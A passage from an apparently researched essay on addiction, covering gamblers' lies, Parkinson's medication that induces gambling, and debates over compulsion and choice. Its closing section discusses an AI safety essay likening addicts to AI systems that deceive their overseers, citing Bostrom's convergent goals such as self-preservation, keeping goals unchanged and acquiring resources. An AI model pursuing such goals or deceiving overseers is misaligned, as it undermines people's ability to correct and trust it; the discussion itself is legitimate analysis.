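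Suppose the man who bets has told his partner for a year that his Saturday five-a-side game ran late. By now he may say it as automatically as other people say "fine, thanks". One Saturday she tells him the pitch flooded and the club cancelled every game. He says he was helping his brother move a sofa, and texts his brother before she can ring him.

Habit could explain the line about football, but not the lie about the sofa. He has never told that lie before, so no reward has followed it and no cue could have come to trigger it. He chose it because it fitted what his partner had just learned and his brother would probably back him up. If she had already spoken to his brother, he would have needed a different story.

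A person with an addiction may be in the habit of lying, in the everyday sense. People likewise suggested that the rats in Singer and colleagues' experiment had got into the habit of solving puzzles. A question about where the person has been may even start him lying before he has thought about it, but he still has to work out a lie that the questioner will believe.

A devaluation test could show which of his lies are habits. Suppose his partner finds the betting account and calmly tells him that she knows everything, so the football story no longer hides anything. If he still says the next Saturday that the game ran late, the lie was at least partly a habit. If he drops the story, or admits to betting but starts hiding how much he lost, he was lying for a purpose. Researchers could ask couples about the weeks after a discovery, although many people would presumably be too embarrassed to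 report a pointless lie.

Goal-directed choice therefore best explains new lies and alibis, including what the gambler says, when he says it and why he changes his story when his partner's knowledge changes. Sensitised "wanting" may explain why the next bet matters enough to lie for, particularly if he no longer enjoys betting much. Robinson and Berridge think that "wanting" can become narrowly focused on one drug, but their account doesn't require planning to become narrow too. Levy's argument from the preparation that goes into lapses supports the same view. Together, "wanting" and goal-directed choice fit the idea of a narrow drive that uses general abilities, though the evidence for each comes from different experiments, many of them on rats.

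Singer and colleagues' experiment with rats can't show how people deceive. Each rat had to discover which movements released a lever. The apparatus had no beliefs, so the rat couldn't mislead it, and nobody would have taken the cocaine away if they had found out what the rat was doing. The rats also had no other reward to choose, as the researchers acknowledge, so the experiment can't show what they would have given up for the drug. They could get more than half of their responses wrong and still get the drug, because a mistake only sent them back to the beginning, whereas a man whose partner catches him in one false alibi will find it much harder to get away with the next.

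## Gambling caused by Parkinson's medication

Some people with Parkinson's disease start gambling heavily as a side effect of a drug prescribed to help them move. Most people with other addictions chose to drink or bet in the first place, so their families can't easily tell what the addiction changed and what was there before. Because the Parkinson's patients got the urge to gamble from a drug they took for a tremor, their cases are probably as close as we can get to a natural experiment on what a new drive does to a person.

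The patients also seem unlikely gamblers. In *The role of dopamine in risk taking*, Clark and Dagher (2014) give the usual description of people with Parkinson's as industrious, punctual, cautious and inflexible. Before they fall ill, they are less likely than other people to smoke or drink.

### What the drugs do

People with Parkinson's lose brain cells that make dopamine, which they need to control their movements. Levodopa, the main treatment, turns into dopamine in the brain. Dopamine agonists, such as pramipexole and ropinirole, stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Doctors also prescribe agonists for restless legs syndrome and some hormonal disorders.

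The drugs act on circuits that have little to do with movement. Pramipexole acts most strongly on D3 receptors. *Drugs-Induced Pathological Gambling* (Scavone, Stelitano and colleagues, 2019) reports that these receptors are mainly in pathways for emotion and pleasure. Stimulating these pathways could make a bet more attractive, as "wanting" does in Robinson and Berridge's theory.

Agonists may also make people learn less from losses. In the model that Clark and Dagher describe, dopamine cells pause when something turns out worse than expected, receptors get less stimulation, and we learn to avoid it. An agonist keeps stimulating the receptors during the pause, so it could partly mask the drop in stimulation. Suppose a man loses £20 on a slot machine ten times and wins £50 once, leaving him £150 down. If each loss affected his learning as though it were only £4, he would learn as though he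 were £10 up.

Clark and Dagher call their account of agonists hypothetical and incomplete, but some evidence fits it. Patients learn better from good outcomes when they are on their medication and from bad outcomes when they are off it. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also reports that patients with these side effects learn less from bad outcomes than other people.

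### How common the problem is

Gambling is one of several impulse control disorders, in which people repeatedly fail to resist doing something harmful. The others are mainly compulsive shopping, binge eating and hypersexuality (excessive sexual thoughts or behaviour). *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a German clinical guideline by Witt, Levin and colleagues (2024), reports that in the largest survey, of over 3,000 patients, 14% had at least one of these disorders and a third of those had several. Among patients taking agonists, 17% had at least one. Clark and Dagher report that taking an agonist multiplied the odds by 2.72, which implies a rate of roughly 7% among patients not taking one.

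A French study followed over 300 patients who had no such behaviours at the start. Specialists interviewed them face to face, and within five years 46% had developed at least one. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study* (Tolosa, Ebersbach and colleagues, 2021) reports that the figure in the French study was 52% for those who had ever taken an agonist, but Witt and colleagues give 46% as the rate among agonist users. PRISM itself was an online survey of 861 patients in six European countries, 45% of whom reported at least one such behaviour.

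These figures differ partly because the 14% covers patients who had a problem at a single point in time, while the French figure includes everyone who developed one over five years, even if it later went away. If ten patients in a hundred developed a disorder each year and recovered a year later, a survey would always find 10%, but a five-year study could find 50%.

PRISM also surveyed patients at a single point in time, but it used a looser definition. It asked patients whether they or people close to them thought they had a problem, and it counted spending too long on hobbies and taking too much medication. Most participants came through patient groups, so people with troublesome side effects may have been keener to reply.

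Studies at two hospitals in Shanghai show how much the measured rate of impulse control problems can depend on the method. Zhang, He and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical characteristics of impulse control and related disorders in Chinese Parkinson's disease*, used a questionnaire that included overuse of medication and pointless repetitive activity, and found problems in 31% of 142 patients. Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), in *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients in Shanghai*, had a specialist confirm each suspected case, and found disorders in 4.15% of 217 patients. The two groups may also have differed in their medication.

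The rates for gambling alone are much lower than these totals. In PRISM, 4.2% of participants reported gambling, compared with 23.2% who reported binge eating. Clark and Dagher put pathological gambling at 1.7–6.1% of people with Parkinson's, and at 0.9–2.5% of the general public over a lifetime. So most patients who develop an impulse control disorder don't become gamblers.

### Whether the drug is the cause

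Doctors prescribe agonists more often to younger patients, who are more prone to these disorders anyway, although Zhang, Wang and colleagues note in their review that age still matters after researchers allow for this difference in prescribing. Parkinson's might also contribute, so the best evidence comes from people who take the drugs for something else. Scavone and colleagues cite a man of 46 who began gambling after he started taking the agonist cabergoline for a pituitary tumour. Clark and Dagher mention similar effects in people with restless legs syndrome and fibromyalgia.

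Another way to test whether a drug causes the behavior is to stop and restart treatment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' review includes a man of 63 who developed an urge to smoke on pramipexole. The urge disappeared when he stopped taking the drug and returned when he switched to ropinirole. Scavone and colleagues found 94 reports of drug-related gambling in Italy's national database, 52 of them involving pramipexole. One patient began gambling within a week of starting pramipexole and recovered completely after he stopped taking it. Doctors submit such reports voluntarily, often with important details missing, so the database can't show how common the problem is.

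In one study that Witt and colleagues cite, 80% of patients were free of the disorder after a dose reduction, and all of those who stopped the drug recovered. Recovery was slower in the French study, where up to half of patients still had symptoms a year after stopping, and 30% did after two years. None of this evidence comes from a randomised trial. Perhaps stopping the drug was not enough for some patients because they had learned to enjoy gambling, or had got into debt and were trying to win the money back.

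The drug very probably causes the disorder in many patients. It is less clear that the drug gives them one narrow drive, since a third of those affected have several disorders.

### What patients told their families

The best-documented case of concealment involves theft rather than gambling. *My husband stole £600k for sex and antiques*, a BBC investigation by Titheradge and Burns, describes Andrew, a solicitor near Manchester who took pramipexole for Parkinson's. Before his diagnosis, he had used webcam and sex-chat sites about once a week. In the year after he started the drug, he made nearly 500 payments to them, almost ten a week. He later spent nearly £80,000 on sex workers in four months and £85,000 on eBay in six months, much of it on antiques.

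Andrew paid for this with about £600,000 stolen from 13 clients, most of them over 80. He had legal authority over many elderly clients' money, and some had dementia, so they were unlikely to check their accounts. We don't know whether he chose them for that reason or only because he had access to their money. His wife knew that he was shopping compulsively but didn't know how much he was spending. He was also treasurer of the local cricket club, according to Today's Wills and Probate's *Cautionary tale of the £600k, six year spending spree*, and people in the area knew nothing about the thefts.

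The judge accepted that the medication had caused Andrew's behaviour, but said that Andrew could still do the rest of his job competently and should have asked for help. He sent Andrew to prison for four years. Legal Futures reports in *SDT strikes off solicitor who admitted he should never have qualified* that the convictions were for fraud by abuse of position. A person can commit that offence without lying, so the case is better evidence of concealment than of lying.

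Andrew's case is also weak evidence about what happens when a patient stops taking the drug. He stopped taking pramipexole as soon as he learned about the side effects, but by then the police had arrested him, so he could hardly have gone on hiding the thefts even if he had stayed on it.

Other patients told someone about their problem while they still had it. Emma, who was taking ropinirole for restless legs, listed the drug on a form for her doctor's surgery and said on it that she was addicted to gambling. Nobody there connected the two, and she lost at least £30,000, according to hirado.hu's *Tönkretette az életem* (2026), a Hungarian summary of BBC reporting. A client whom the law firm Leigh Day calls Janet told her doctor about her worrying new spending habits and later worked out the cause herself, according to the firm's *Probation officer who took Ropinirole for three years fell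 into uncontrolled spending* (2023).

In other cases it is hard to tell whether anyone lied. AFP interviewed a French patient, Jean-Michel, for *Pour les malades de Parkinson, le délicat sujet des effets secondaires*. His bank account showed up to 500 gambling debits a month, of €50 to €100 each. He found this hard to explain to his wife and children, which suggests that they didn't know at the time, but he may have said nothing rather than lied. Compensation claims don't help much either, because they depend on whether anyone warned the patient. For example, in Leigh Day's *Man left with compulsive gambling habit not warned about side effects* (2015), a man who lost over £70,000 received compensation because his hospital hadn't warned him.

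In *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*, Staubo, Størset and colleagues (2026) gave two questionnaires to 42 patients on dopamine agonists and to each patient's relative or other caregiver. The study compared their reports but did not test whether they were honest. If patients were hiding their problems from the researchers but not from their families, the caregivers should have reported more problems than the patients did. On one questionnaire, the average totals were nearly the same (8.7 for patients and 8.4 for caregivers). On the other, patients reported more problems than their caregivers did, including more gambling.

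The most serious cases suggest concealment more strongly. Five patients scored above the threshold for a disorder, but only two of their caregivers agreed. The other three patients had reported hypersexuality. Staubo and colleagues speculate that people with severe problems may hide them from caregivers because they are ashamed or don't want to give up the drug. If so, these three hid the problem at home but told the researchers, as people with other addictions often do when honesty is safe. But the caregivers may not have known because sexual thoughts are private, or they may have known and not wanted to write them down.

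No patient in the study scored above the threshold for gambling, so the study can't show whether gamblers hide their losses. Fewer than half of the 100 patients in the wider project had a caregiver who took part, and patients with something to hide had a good reason not to invite one. In an earlier Swiss study of 64 patient-caregiver pairs, caregivers reported more hypersexuality, medication overuse and pointless repetitive activity in the patients than the patients themselves did. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' review attributes such underreporting to poor insight, denial and shame, and only some of it involves lying.

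The evidence that these patients lie is therefore anecdotal, and nobody seems to have measured whether the lying stops when doctors cut the dose. Researchers could compare patients' accounts of their spending with their bank statements before a planned dose reduction and again six months later. If patients lie so that they can keep gambling, they should tell fewer new lies as the gambling stops.

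### Whether a new drive is enough

Andrew's case suggests that a drug can strengthen someone's desires while leaving him able to plan and hide what he is doing. The case does not show that a new drive alone turns an honest, cautious person into a careful deceiver.

The medication may greatly strengthen an old taste rather than create an entirely new drive. Andrew already used webcam sites and loved history before he spent a fortune on sex and antiques. *Psychosis and concurrent impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* describes a man who had played cards with friends since he was 20, without serious losses. At 52, while taking pramipexole and levodopa, he began playing slot machines alone every day and through the night.

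Affected patients are also less cautious than the usual description suggests. As with addiction in general, the risk factors include a personal or family history of addiction and a liking for novelty. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, found that those affected were more likely to have had such problems before. But people who aren't impulsive may also be at risk. Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018), in *Parkinson's Disease*, conclude that impulsivity makes the disorders more severe but doesn't cause them.

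Some of the caution may be a symptom of Parkinson's. A neurologist told AFP that agonists can restore vitality that younger patients have lost, and that this can go too far. If so, a patient who starts taking risks may be partly returning to how he was before he fell ill.

Agonists can affect judgement as well as desire, which is a more serious problem for the natural experiment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' review links them to a stronger preference for small immediate rewards over larger delayed ones. A patient might take £40 today over £60 next month, and for the same reason give too little weight to the chance of being caught next year. He could then steal more readily even if he wanted the money no more than before. This might explain why Andrew stole, but it doesn't explain so well how he avoided discovery long enough to take £600,000. Some studies of planning and memory found that patients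 with impulse control disorders did worse than other patients, while other studies found no difference, so many patients with these disorders can probably still plan.

Publicized cases also give a distorted picture. Hirado.hu reported that over 250 people had contacted the BBC about these drugs, and that many had lost marriages or run up huge debts. Someone who lost £300 and told his wife the same evening would have little reason to call a journalist. Patients who successfully hid their gambling are also missing from these reports. People who go to court have an incentive to blame the drug for things they might have done anyway.

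Even a strong new drive doesn't always lead to concealment. Emma and Janet told their doctors while they were still losing money. They may have wanted help, or not expected their doctors to stop them from gambling. Other patients may keep quiet because they fear their doctor will take them off the drug. Pramipexole reduced Andrew's tremor so much that he went back to playing tennis. A patient who benefits that much might hide her gambling from her neurologist even if she badly wanted to stop.

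## Compulsion and choice

A patient who badly wants to stop gambling places another bet on Friday and tells nobody. She says she couldn't help it, but she chose an evening when her husband was out. Whether she was compelled depends partly on what "compelled" means, and writers on addiction use the word in at least three ways.

### What "compelled" could mean

Taken literally, compulsion means having a desire that one would act on whatever the consequences. In 1890 the psychologist William James quoted a drinker who said he would walk in front of a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, think a real drinker would go round the cannon or wait for a lull in the firing. They couldn't tell whether James had made the quotation up, but Pickard (2024), in *Craving for drugs*, traces it to the physician Benjamin Rush in 1812.

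In a weaker sense, a compelled person could resist, but only by enduring something severe, such as a sleepless night of distress. Holton and Berridge think this describes addiction much better. In a third sense, a compelled person acts against her own judgement. The philosopher Owen Flanagan, whom Pickard quotes, wrote that during his own addiction he sincerely wanted not to use, told his family so, and used "again and again".

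Acts that are very hard to resist often go against the person's own judgement, but either can happen without the other. A man who takes a fourth biscuit while thinking he has had enough acts against his judgement, though he could easily have stopped. A prisoner who gives up a name under torture would have found it very hard to stay silent, but may think, even at the time, that talking is sensible.

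The literal sense of "can't" appeals to theorists because it explains why people with addictions don't stop. A chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy and Science of Addiction* sets out the usual reasoning: they would stop if they could, but they can't, so they don't. If "can't" only means "would find it very hard", this explanation is incomplete, because people do very hard things when enough depends on it. We would still need to know why someone whose marriage was at stake didn't stop.

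The philosopher Gary Watson doubts that any desire is literally irresistible. If you push a stone slab with all your strength and it doesn't move, you can't move it. But Watson argues that you can't put all your strength into resisting your own desire, because part of you still wants the thing you're resisting. Pickard agrees with his conclusion but not with this argument, since it applies only to creatures that can struggle with themselves. Rats presumably can't, yet a rat could still have a desire it always acted on. She thinks we should ask whether anything would change the behaviour.

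To show that something would stop an addicted person from drinking, Pickard imagines a man with a severe alcohol problem who is about to drink his first vodka of the day. A bartender he trusts tells him either that the glass holds poison, that there is a one in ten chance it does, or that one-tenth of the drink is something that will make him sick. Pickard predicts that he won't drink pure poison unless he wants to die. She expects that some people would drink in the other two cases, but fewer as the risk of poison or the dose of the sickening substance rose.

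Nobody has run this experiment, and the version with pure poison doesn't test much, because the man wants vodka and the glass has none. The other two versions are better tests. If a large enough risk would stop everyone, no craving for drink is literally irresistible. But a desire that gives way only to a serious risk of poisoning could still override every reason not to drink that comes up in an ordinary week. Holton and Berridge also think it would be rash to say that no desire is ever irresistible, partly because it isn't clear whether "irresistible" means that no incentive would overcome the desire or that none could.

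### Frankfurt's two addicts

In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the strength of a desire from the person's attitude to it. He imagined two addicts whose desire for a drug is equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it. The willing addict is happy with his, and would try to restore the desire if it began to fade. Both will take the drug, but only the unwilling addict is moved by a desire he doesn't want to act on.

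Frankfurt explained the difference through second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. The gambler's desire to bet is first-order, and her wish that she didn't want to bet, or that the desire would stop moving her, is second-order. A person can endorse a weak desire or reject a strong one, so we can't tell from the strength of someone's desire to gamble whether she endorses it.

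Concealment doesn't distinguish the willing addict from the unwilling one either. The willing addict might hide his drug so that nobody takes it away, and the unwilling addict might hide his out of shame. Their responses to an offer of help would distinguish them better. If a doctor had a pill that permanently removed the desire, the unwilling addict should take it and the willing addict should refuse. A gambler who asks her husband to keep her bank card is behaving like the unwilling addict, at least on the day she asks.

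Frankfurt stipulated that the desire was irresistible, and Pickard lists him among the philosophers who have defended that picture of addiction. His distinction is still useful if the desire is only strong. Watson instead counts a desire as compulsive if it is so strong that we couldn't reasonably expect even a strong-willed person to resist it. This standard doesn't require proof that resistance was impossible, but it makes compulsion partly a moral question. We might not expect a woman in terrible distress to refuse a drink alone at home, but we would expect her to refuse it if she were about to drive her children to school. The same desire could therefore count as compulsive in the first situation but not in the second.

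### Waiting until the house is empty

The man who keeps vodka in the garage has his wife at home all Sunday, and he doesn't touch the bottle until she goes out at six. This looks like good evidence that he can resist. The argument runs:

1. On Sunday afternoon he strongly wants a drink, and he could walk to the garage and have one.
2. He doesn't, because his wife would notice.
3. If his desire were irresistible, he would drink whatever reason he had to wait.

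His desire that afternoon was therefore not irresistible. Holton and Berridge make much the same argument about smokers on aeroplanes, who wait until after the flight to smoke.

The argument is valid, but the first premise may be false. Pickard cites a study in which smokers developed cravings only towards the end of a flight, when they believed they would soon be able to smoke. The cravings were about equally strong after short and long flights. So at three o'clock, with no chance of a drink, the man in the house may hardly have wanted one and may have had nothing to resist. His craving may have started when his wife picked up her car keys. In that case his desire responds to opportunity, which doesn't show that he can resist it.

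In a clearer case, he has already poured the vodka when he hears her car in the drive, and he puts the glass behind the paint tins. He wants the drink at that moment, since he was about to have it, and he stops for a reason.

The man's careful timing shows only that he can choose when to drink. Someone with a full bladder can wait for the interval at the theatre, but can't decide to give up urinating. The man may be able to wait until six but not until Thursday, in which case he could time his drinking carefully and still have little control over whether he drinks at all.

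Pickard accepts that people with addictions who are trying to abstain will quite probably use again. But she rejects the idea that a craving builds up until it becomes irresistible. She prefers an explanation from the philosopher Chandra Sripada, who points out that self-control takes several steps, including noticing the craving, paying attention and thinking it through. Any of these steps can go wrong, and someone who has to repeat them many times a day will eventually make a mistake.

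Small error rates add up quickly. Suppose the man has five cravings a day and resists each one 99 times out of 100. His chance of getting through a 30-day month without a drink is 0.99 multiplied by itself 150 times, or about 22%. If he resisted 999 times out of 1,000, it would be 86%. He would be very good at resisting in both cases, and in the first he would probably still drink within the month. (The calculation assumes that every craving is equally hard and that one has no effect on the next, which is unlikely to be quite true.)

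If pressure builds as it does behind a dam, each further day without a drink should make the next craving harder to resist. If Sripada is right that people lapse through occasional errors, the risk per craving should stay roughly level, or fall as they get better at resisting. In the flight study, longer abstinence didn't bring stronger cravings, which fits Sripada's explanation, but the smokers went only a few hours without a cigarette.

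Concealment is therefore strong evidence against the literal sense of compulsion but only weak evidence against the other two. Putting that glass down could have been very hard for the man, and he may have thought all along that he shouldn't drink it. To find out whether he can go without drinking for months, we need evidence about what happens when the reasons to abstain also last for months.

### What incentives change

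Some early experiments on rats seemed to show that nothing could compete with a drug. Pickard describes one in which rats with unlimited access to cocaine pressed a lever for the drug so persistently that they neglected food and water. Within three weeks, 90% had died.

Those rats lived alone in bare cages. When Serge Ahmed's group let rats choose between a lever for cocaine and a lever for sweet water, about 90% chose the water, even when the dose of cocaine was high, the water required more presses, and the rats had a long history of taking increasing amounts of cocaine. Marco Venniro and colleagues offered the company of another rat instead of sweet water, and almost all the rats chose company over the drug. They went back to the drug if choosing company brought a strong enough shock, or if the other rat took too long to appear.

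The rats may prefer sweet water partly because it arrives within seconds, whereas a drug in the vein takes longer to have its full effect. Pickard notes that delaying both rewards shifted the rats' choices towards the drug. The choices also don't prove that the rats were weighing their options, because Vandaele and colleagues found that a preference for water could be a habit. But the experiments do refute the idea that rats choose a drug whatever else is on offer.

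When people choose between a drug and another reward, their choice depends partly on the size, cost and delay of each reward and on the threat of punishment. Contingency management uses this to treat addiction. Patients give regular urine samples and earn a small prize, a voucher or money for each clean one. In one version, the "therapeutic workplace", abstinent patients get training and a paid job. Pickard calls the treatment highly effective, and Vandaele and colleagues note that vouchers have helped people stay off cocaine in the long term.

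To be sure that the incentive itself causes any improvement, a trial should give a comparison group the same tests, attention and vouchers regardless of their test results. Otherwise patients might improve because a friendly nurse sees them three times a week.

It is odd that a small voucher could succeed where the threat of divorce had failed. Pickard suggests two ways such incentives might work. A job may be worth more to the patient than the drug. A small voucher probably isn't, but it may make him stop and think, and his larger reasons then count for more. Holton and Berridge emphasise timing. Someone can always tell himself that one more dose won't ruin his health and that he could give up tomorrow, but if he takes the drug he will lose the voucher today.

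Anaesthetists and airline pilots have a much larger incentive to stop when their employers have caught them using drugs and they must take frequent random tests or lose their jobs. Holton and Berridge report that people in this position are "remarkably good at giving up". The finding is important evidence because it concerns abstinence and not just delay. An anaesthetist under random testing can't just put off using drugs until the house is empty, since a test may come at any time.

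Monitoring also removes the option of hiding. Before anyone caught her, the anaesthetist could take drugs and keep her job if she hid the drugs well. If the chance of discovery on any one day was 1 in 200, even a severe penalty might have had little effect on what she did that day. Under testing, she has to choose between the drug and the job. Her earlier failure to stop is therefore weak evidence that she couldn't. People who conceal their addiction well face fewer consequences for continuing, which may be one reason they stay addicted for a long time.

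These professionals have unusually good reasons to stop, though, and most have a home, savings and colleagues who want them back. An unemployed man with no licence to lose may do much worse under the same testing. Recovery rates for monitored professionals also depend on whom researchers count. In a hypothetical programme, 100 doctors enrol, 20 drop out or lose their licences in the first few months, and 68 of the remaining 80 never fail a test. The success rate is 85% if researchers count only the doctors who stayed, but 68% if they count everyone who enrolled. Doctors who do well for five years might also relapse when the testing ends.

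### Ordinary choices, or something stranger

The psychologist Gene Heyman takes this evidence to show that addiction involves ordinary choice. As Holton and Berridge summarise his argument, national surveys find that most people with addictions have stopped by their mid-thirties, often with little help, and most of those who don't stop have other psychiatric illnesses. He thinks people go wrong by comparing only today's options. Drinking today looks better than not drinking today, but every drink makes future days worse, so a series of choices that each seemed sensible leaves them worse off overall.

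Heyman uses surveys of the whole population because patients in clinics are a misleading sample. If ten people in a town became addicted each year, and eight of them recovered after two years and two after twenty, the town would at any time have 16 people with short addictions and 40 with long ones. A doctor there would mostly meet people with long addictions and could easily conclude that recovery is rare, although four in five people recover after two years.

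Pickard also thinks that people with addictions choose to use drugs, but she puts more weight on what the drugs do for them. In a 2017 interview with Winsby for the Rotman Institute of Philosophy, she said that having the power to do otherwise means responding to incentives, and that people with addictions evidently respond to them. Many have hard lives with few good alternatives, and drugs relieve suffering. She doesn't conclude that they deserve blame because they have a choice. If stopping would cause enough suffering, she thinks that suffering may excuse a person's drug use as duress does, and sometimes even justify it.

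Holton and Berridge reply that choice can't be the whole explanation. If it were, people who had gone through withdrawal should be the least likely to take the drug, because the suffering of stopping is behind them and they know better than anyone how bad addiction is. Instead, they are much more likely to take it than people who never started. This is a good objection to theories on which people keep using mainly to avoid withdrawal. It is less damaging to Pickard's account, since someone whose life was miserable before she took heroin will often find it just as miserable after she quits.

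Holton and Berridge think the missing part is what Robinson and Berridge's theory calls "wanting", which doesn't depend on expected pleasure. Their main evidence is an experiment by Cindy Wyvell. Rats learned to press a lever for sugar, and separately learned that a certain sound meant free sugar. Wyvell then put amphetamine into the rats' brains to raise their dopamine. The rats showed no sign of liking sugar more, and in silence they pressed the lever no more than undrugged rats did. When the sound played, they pressed over four times as often as before, and over 50% more than undrugged rats that heard it. The effect stopped when the sound stopped.

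The rats' opinion of sugar is unlikely to have risen and fallen with the sound. In people, such a desire could explain why a woman who thinks at breakfast that betting is worthless badly wants to bet when she sees an advert at lunch. Holton and Berridge describe a craving as halfway between a desire and an intention because, unlike an ordinary desire, it leads to action unless self-control stops it. Self-control takes effort and weakens with stress and tiredness, and people use it less if they think it is bound to fail. Since rats have much less self-control than people, Wyvell's experiment can show how cravings arise but not how often people could have resisted them.

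Pickard reports some evidence that these cravings aren't unusually strong. People addicted to cocaine rated drugs as less pleasant or desirable than food and sex in general, though the order reversed when they imagined being high. In brain scans, heavy smokers and heavy users of alcohol and cocaine responded to drug cues much as healthy people responded to pictures of food. The ratings aren't very convincing, because they mix up wanting with liking. The scans are better evidence, but cravings that produce similar brain responses may not be equally easy to resist.

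### The brain disease view

The US National Institute on Drug Abuse holds that addiction is a brain disease of compulsion. A popular book that Holton and Berridge quote argues that willpower can't be the problem, because addiction occurs in a dopamine system "not under conscious control". Holton and Berridge agree about the dopamine system but reject the conclusion, because we can decide how to act on what we see even though we don't control what our eyes show us.

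Defenders of the brain disease view can accept all the evidence about incentives if they stop using "compulsion" literally. A man with a damaged knee will walk faster for £100 even though his knee is still damaged. Pickard accepts that addiction could be a brain disease that affects how people choose, but she objects to the claim that it takes choice away. In the 2017 interview, she added that this claim harms patients because people who believe they have no choice see no point in trying to choose differently.

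Krieger, in *Torturous Withdrawal*, defends the idea of compulsion in a different way. He accepts that people with addictions usually use drugs freely, but argues that the emotional pain of withdrawal is sometimes severe enough to defeat even the best attempts to abstain. Critics of the idea often compare heroin withdrawal to flu. Krieger thinks they overlook the anxiety and distress, which can be intense even when the physical symptoms are mild. Some people who give up gambling experience these feelings too.

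On Krieger's account, the pain works by changing what the person believes. A woman on her fourth day without heroin becomes unable to believe that she can stand any more pain. Nobody can sincerely intend to do what they are sure they can't do, so she can no longer intend to abstain, and without that intention she can't abstain. Krieger calls this "pathodoxastic" compulsion, which roughly means compulsion through a belief that suffering forces on someone.

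This kind of compulsion is compatible with careful concealment. The woman can no longer intend to abstain, but she can still plan. She can wait for her mother to leave, invent an errand and meet a dealer two streets away from anyone she knows. The argument from concealment shows that she could delay using, which Krieger can accept.

The argument is weakest in its claim that the pain forces the belief. A large reward for one more hour might change her mind, which would mean the belief responds to incentives. Withdrawal also can't explain every case, since people act addictively before it could have begun and remain vulnerable long after it has ended (Holton, 2009, *Addiction II*). Krieger doesn't claim that it can. He thinks different addictions, and perhaps different people, may involve different kinds of compulsion.

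Pickard draws a similar lesson about craving. She distinguishes three kinds: cravings set off by cues, as in Holton and Berridge's theory; cravings for something the drug does, such as relieving withdrawal; and cravings that come from what the drug means to the person. Cravings set off by cues can baffle the person who has them, since they needn't serve any purpose. Cravings for something the drug does depend on having learned from experience that it does it. Some patients who have become dependent on painkillers in hospital go home, feel dreadful and assume they have flu. They don't crave opioids, because they have never learned that an opioid would help.

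Pickard's book, *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?* (2026), develops this into a general theory. The title refers to the rats that pressed the lever until they died, which she thinks they did because they had nothing better to do. According to the Publishers Weekly review, she argues that no single theory fits every addiction, and that the "diseased brain" model takes away people's agency. She also discusses people who identify as addicts. For them, she explained in the interview, stopping can mean losing friends, a daily routine and a sense of who they are.

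This variety is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. If a man keeps drinking after his life improves, Pickard can attribute his craving to a cue or to what alcohol means to him. She would need to say in advance which kind of craving he has and what should help. For example, a better job should help someone who drinks to escape misery more than someone whose cravings start whenever he passes a certain pub.

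### Promises that were sincere

People with addictions also break promises, and their families often count these broken promises as lies. A promise is a lie only if the person doesn't mean it when they make it, and theories of how people value the future suggest that many broken promises were sincere.

People generally value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that this discounting follows a hyperbolic curve, which is steep for short delays and flatter for long ones. A common formula is:

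value = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is how much the reward is worth when it arrives, D is the delay in days, and k measures how impatient the person is. On the 1st of the month, a gambler promises her husband that she won't bet on the big match on the 21st. Betting on it would be worth 50 to her. If she doesn't bet, they can afford a weekend away on the 31st, which would be worth 100. Her k is 0.5.

| Date | Days until the match | Value of the bet | Value of the weekend away |
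|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 13th | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 18th | 3 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 21st | 0 | 50 | 16.7 |

On the 1st she prefers the weekend away, so she can sincerely promise not to bet. On the 13th she values the two equally, and after that she prefers the bet. Her preference changes because the bet has come closer, and a nearby reward gains value faster than one ten days further off. She hasn't learned anything new about either.

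Her change of preference depends on the shape of the curve as well as her impatience. If both rewards instead lost 10% of their value for each day of delay, she would value the bet more than the weekend away on both dates, by 50 to 34.9 on the 21st and by 6.1 to 4.2 on the 1st. She would have wanted to bet all along, so a promise not to bet would have been a lie.

The same words can therefore be honest on one date and dishonest on another. If her husband asks again on the 18th and she repeats her promise while already planning the bet, she is lying. The promise also gives her more to hide, since he now expects her not to bet at all. If she has made and broken the same promise every month for a year, she has good evidence that she will break it again on the 21st. She may still want to keep it, but if she tells him that she certainly will, she is either in denial or lying.

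The numbers in the example are extreme, since a k of 0.5 means she would accept about £17 today instead of £100 in ten days. Discounting also does not easily explain the people who most interest Holton and Berridge, those who relapse long after withdrawal because they happened to see a cue. A cue can change someone's mind within a minute, when the delays have hardly changed. Probably she wants to bet more as the match gets closer, and then an advert for it strengthens that desire.

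If she knows her preference will change, she can act before it does. On the 1st she would willingly give her husband her bank card until the end of the month, to protect the preference she has that day. By the 18th she will want the card back, and if he refuses, she may open a second account.

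## Whether a narrow goal recruits planning and deception in AI

In an essay on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner compare people with addictions to AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them. Mir-Montazeri draws on her work as a doctor on a psychiatric ward. They describe a young man they call Dave, a composite of several patients, who started using drugs, mostly heroin, at 14 and later became homeless. He keeps coming home in tears and asking to sleep on the couch for a few nights. Each time, his family believes he has changed, and a few days later he disappears with their money and anything else he can carry.

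The essay applies an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to people like Dave. Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same instrumental goals, because some things help achieve almost any goal. He listed five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner think people with addictions do three of these: they acquire resources, improve their technology and keep their goals unchanged.

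Two seems a fairer count. They admit in a note that keeping goals unchanged is "a stretch". Their evidence is that being around other drug users makes it harder to stop, and they accept that the individual probably doesn't intend this. Many people with addictions try to get rid of the goal, like the gambler who asks her husband to keep her bank card. Acquiring resources is also weak evidence that addiction is special, since nearly everyone wants money.

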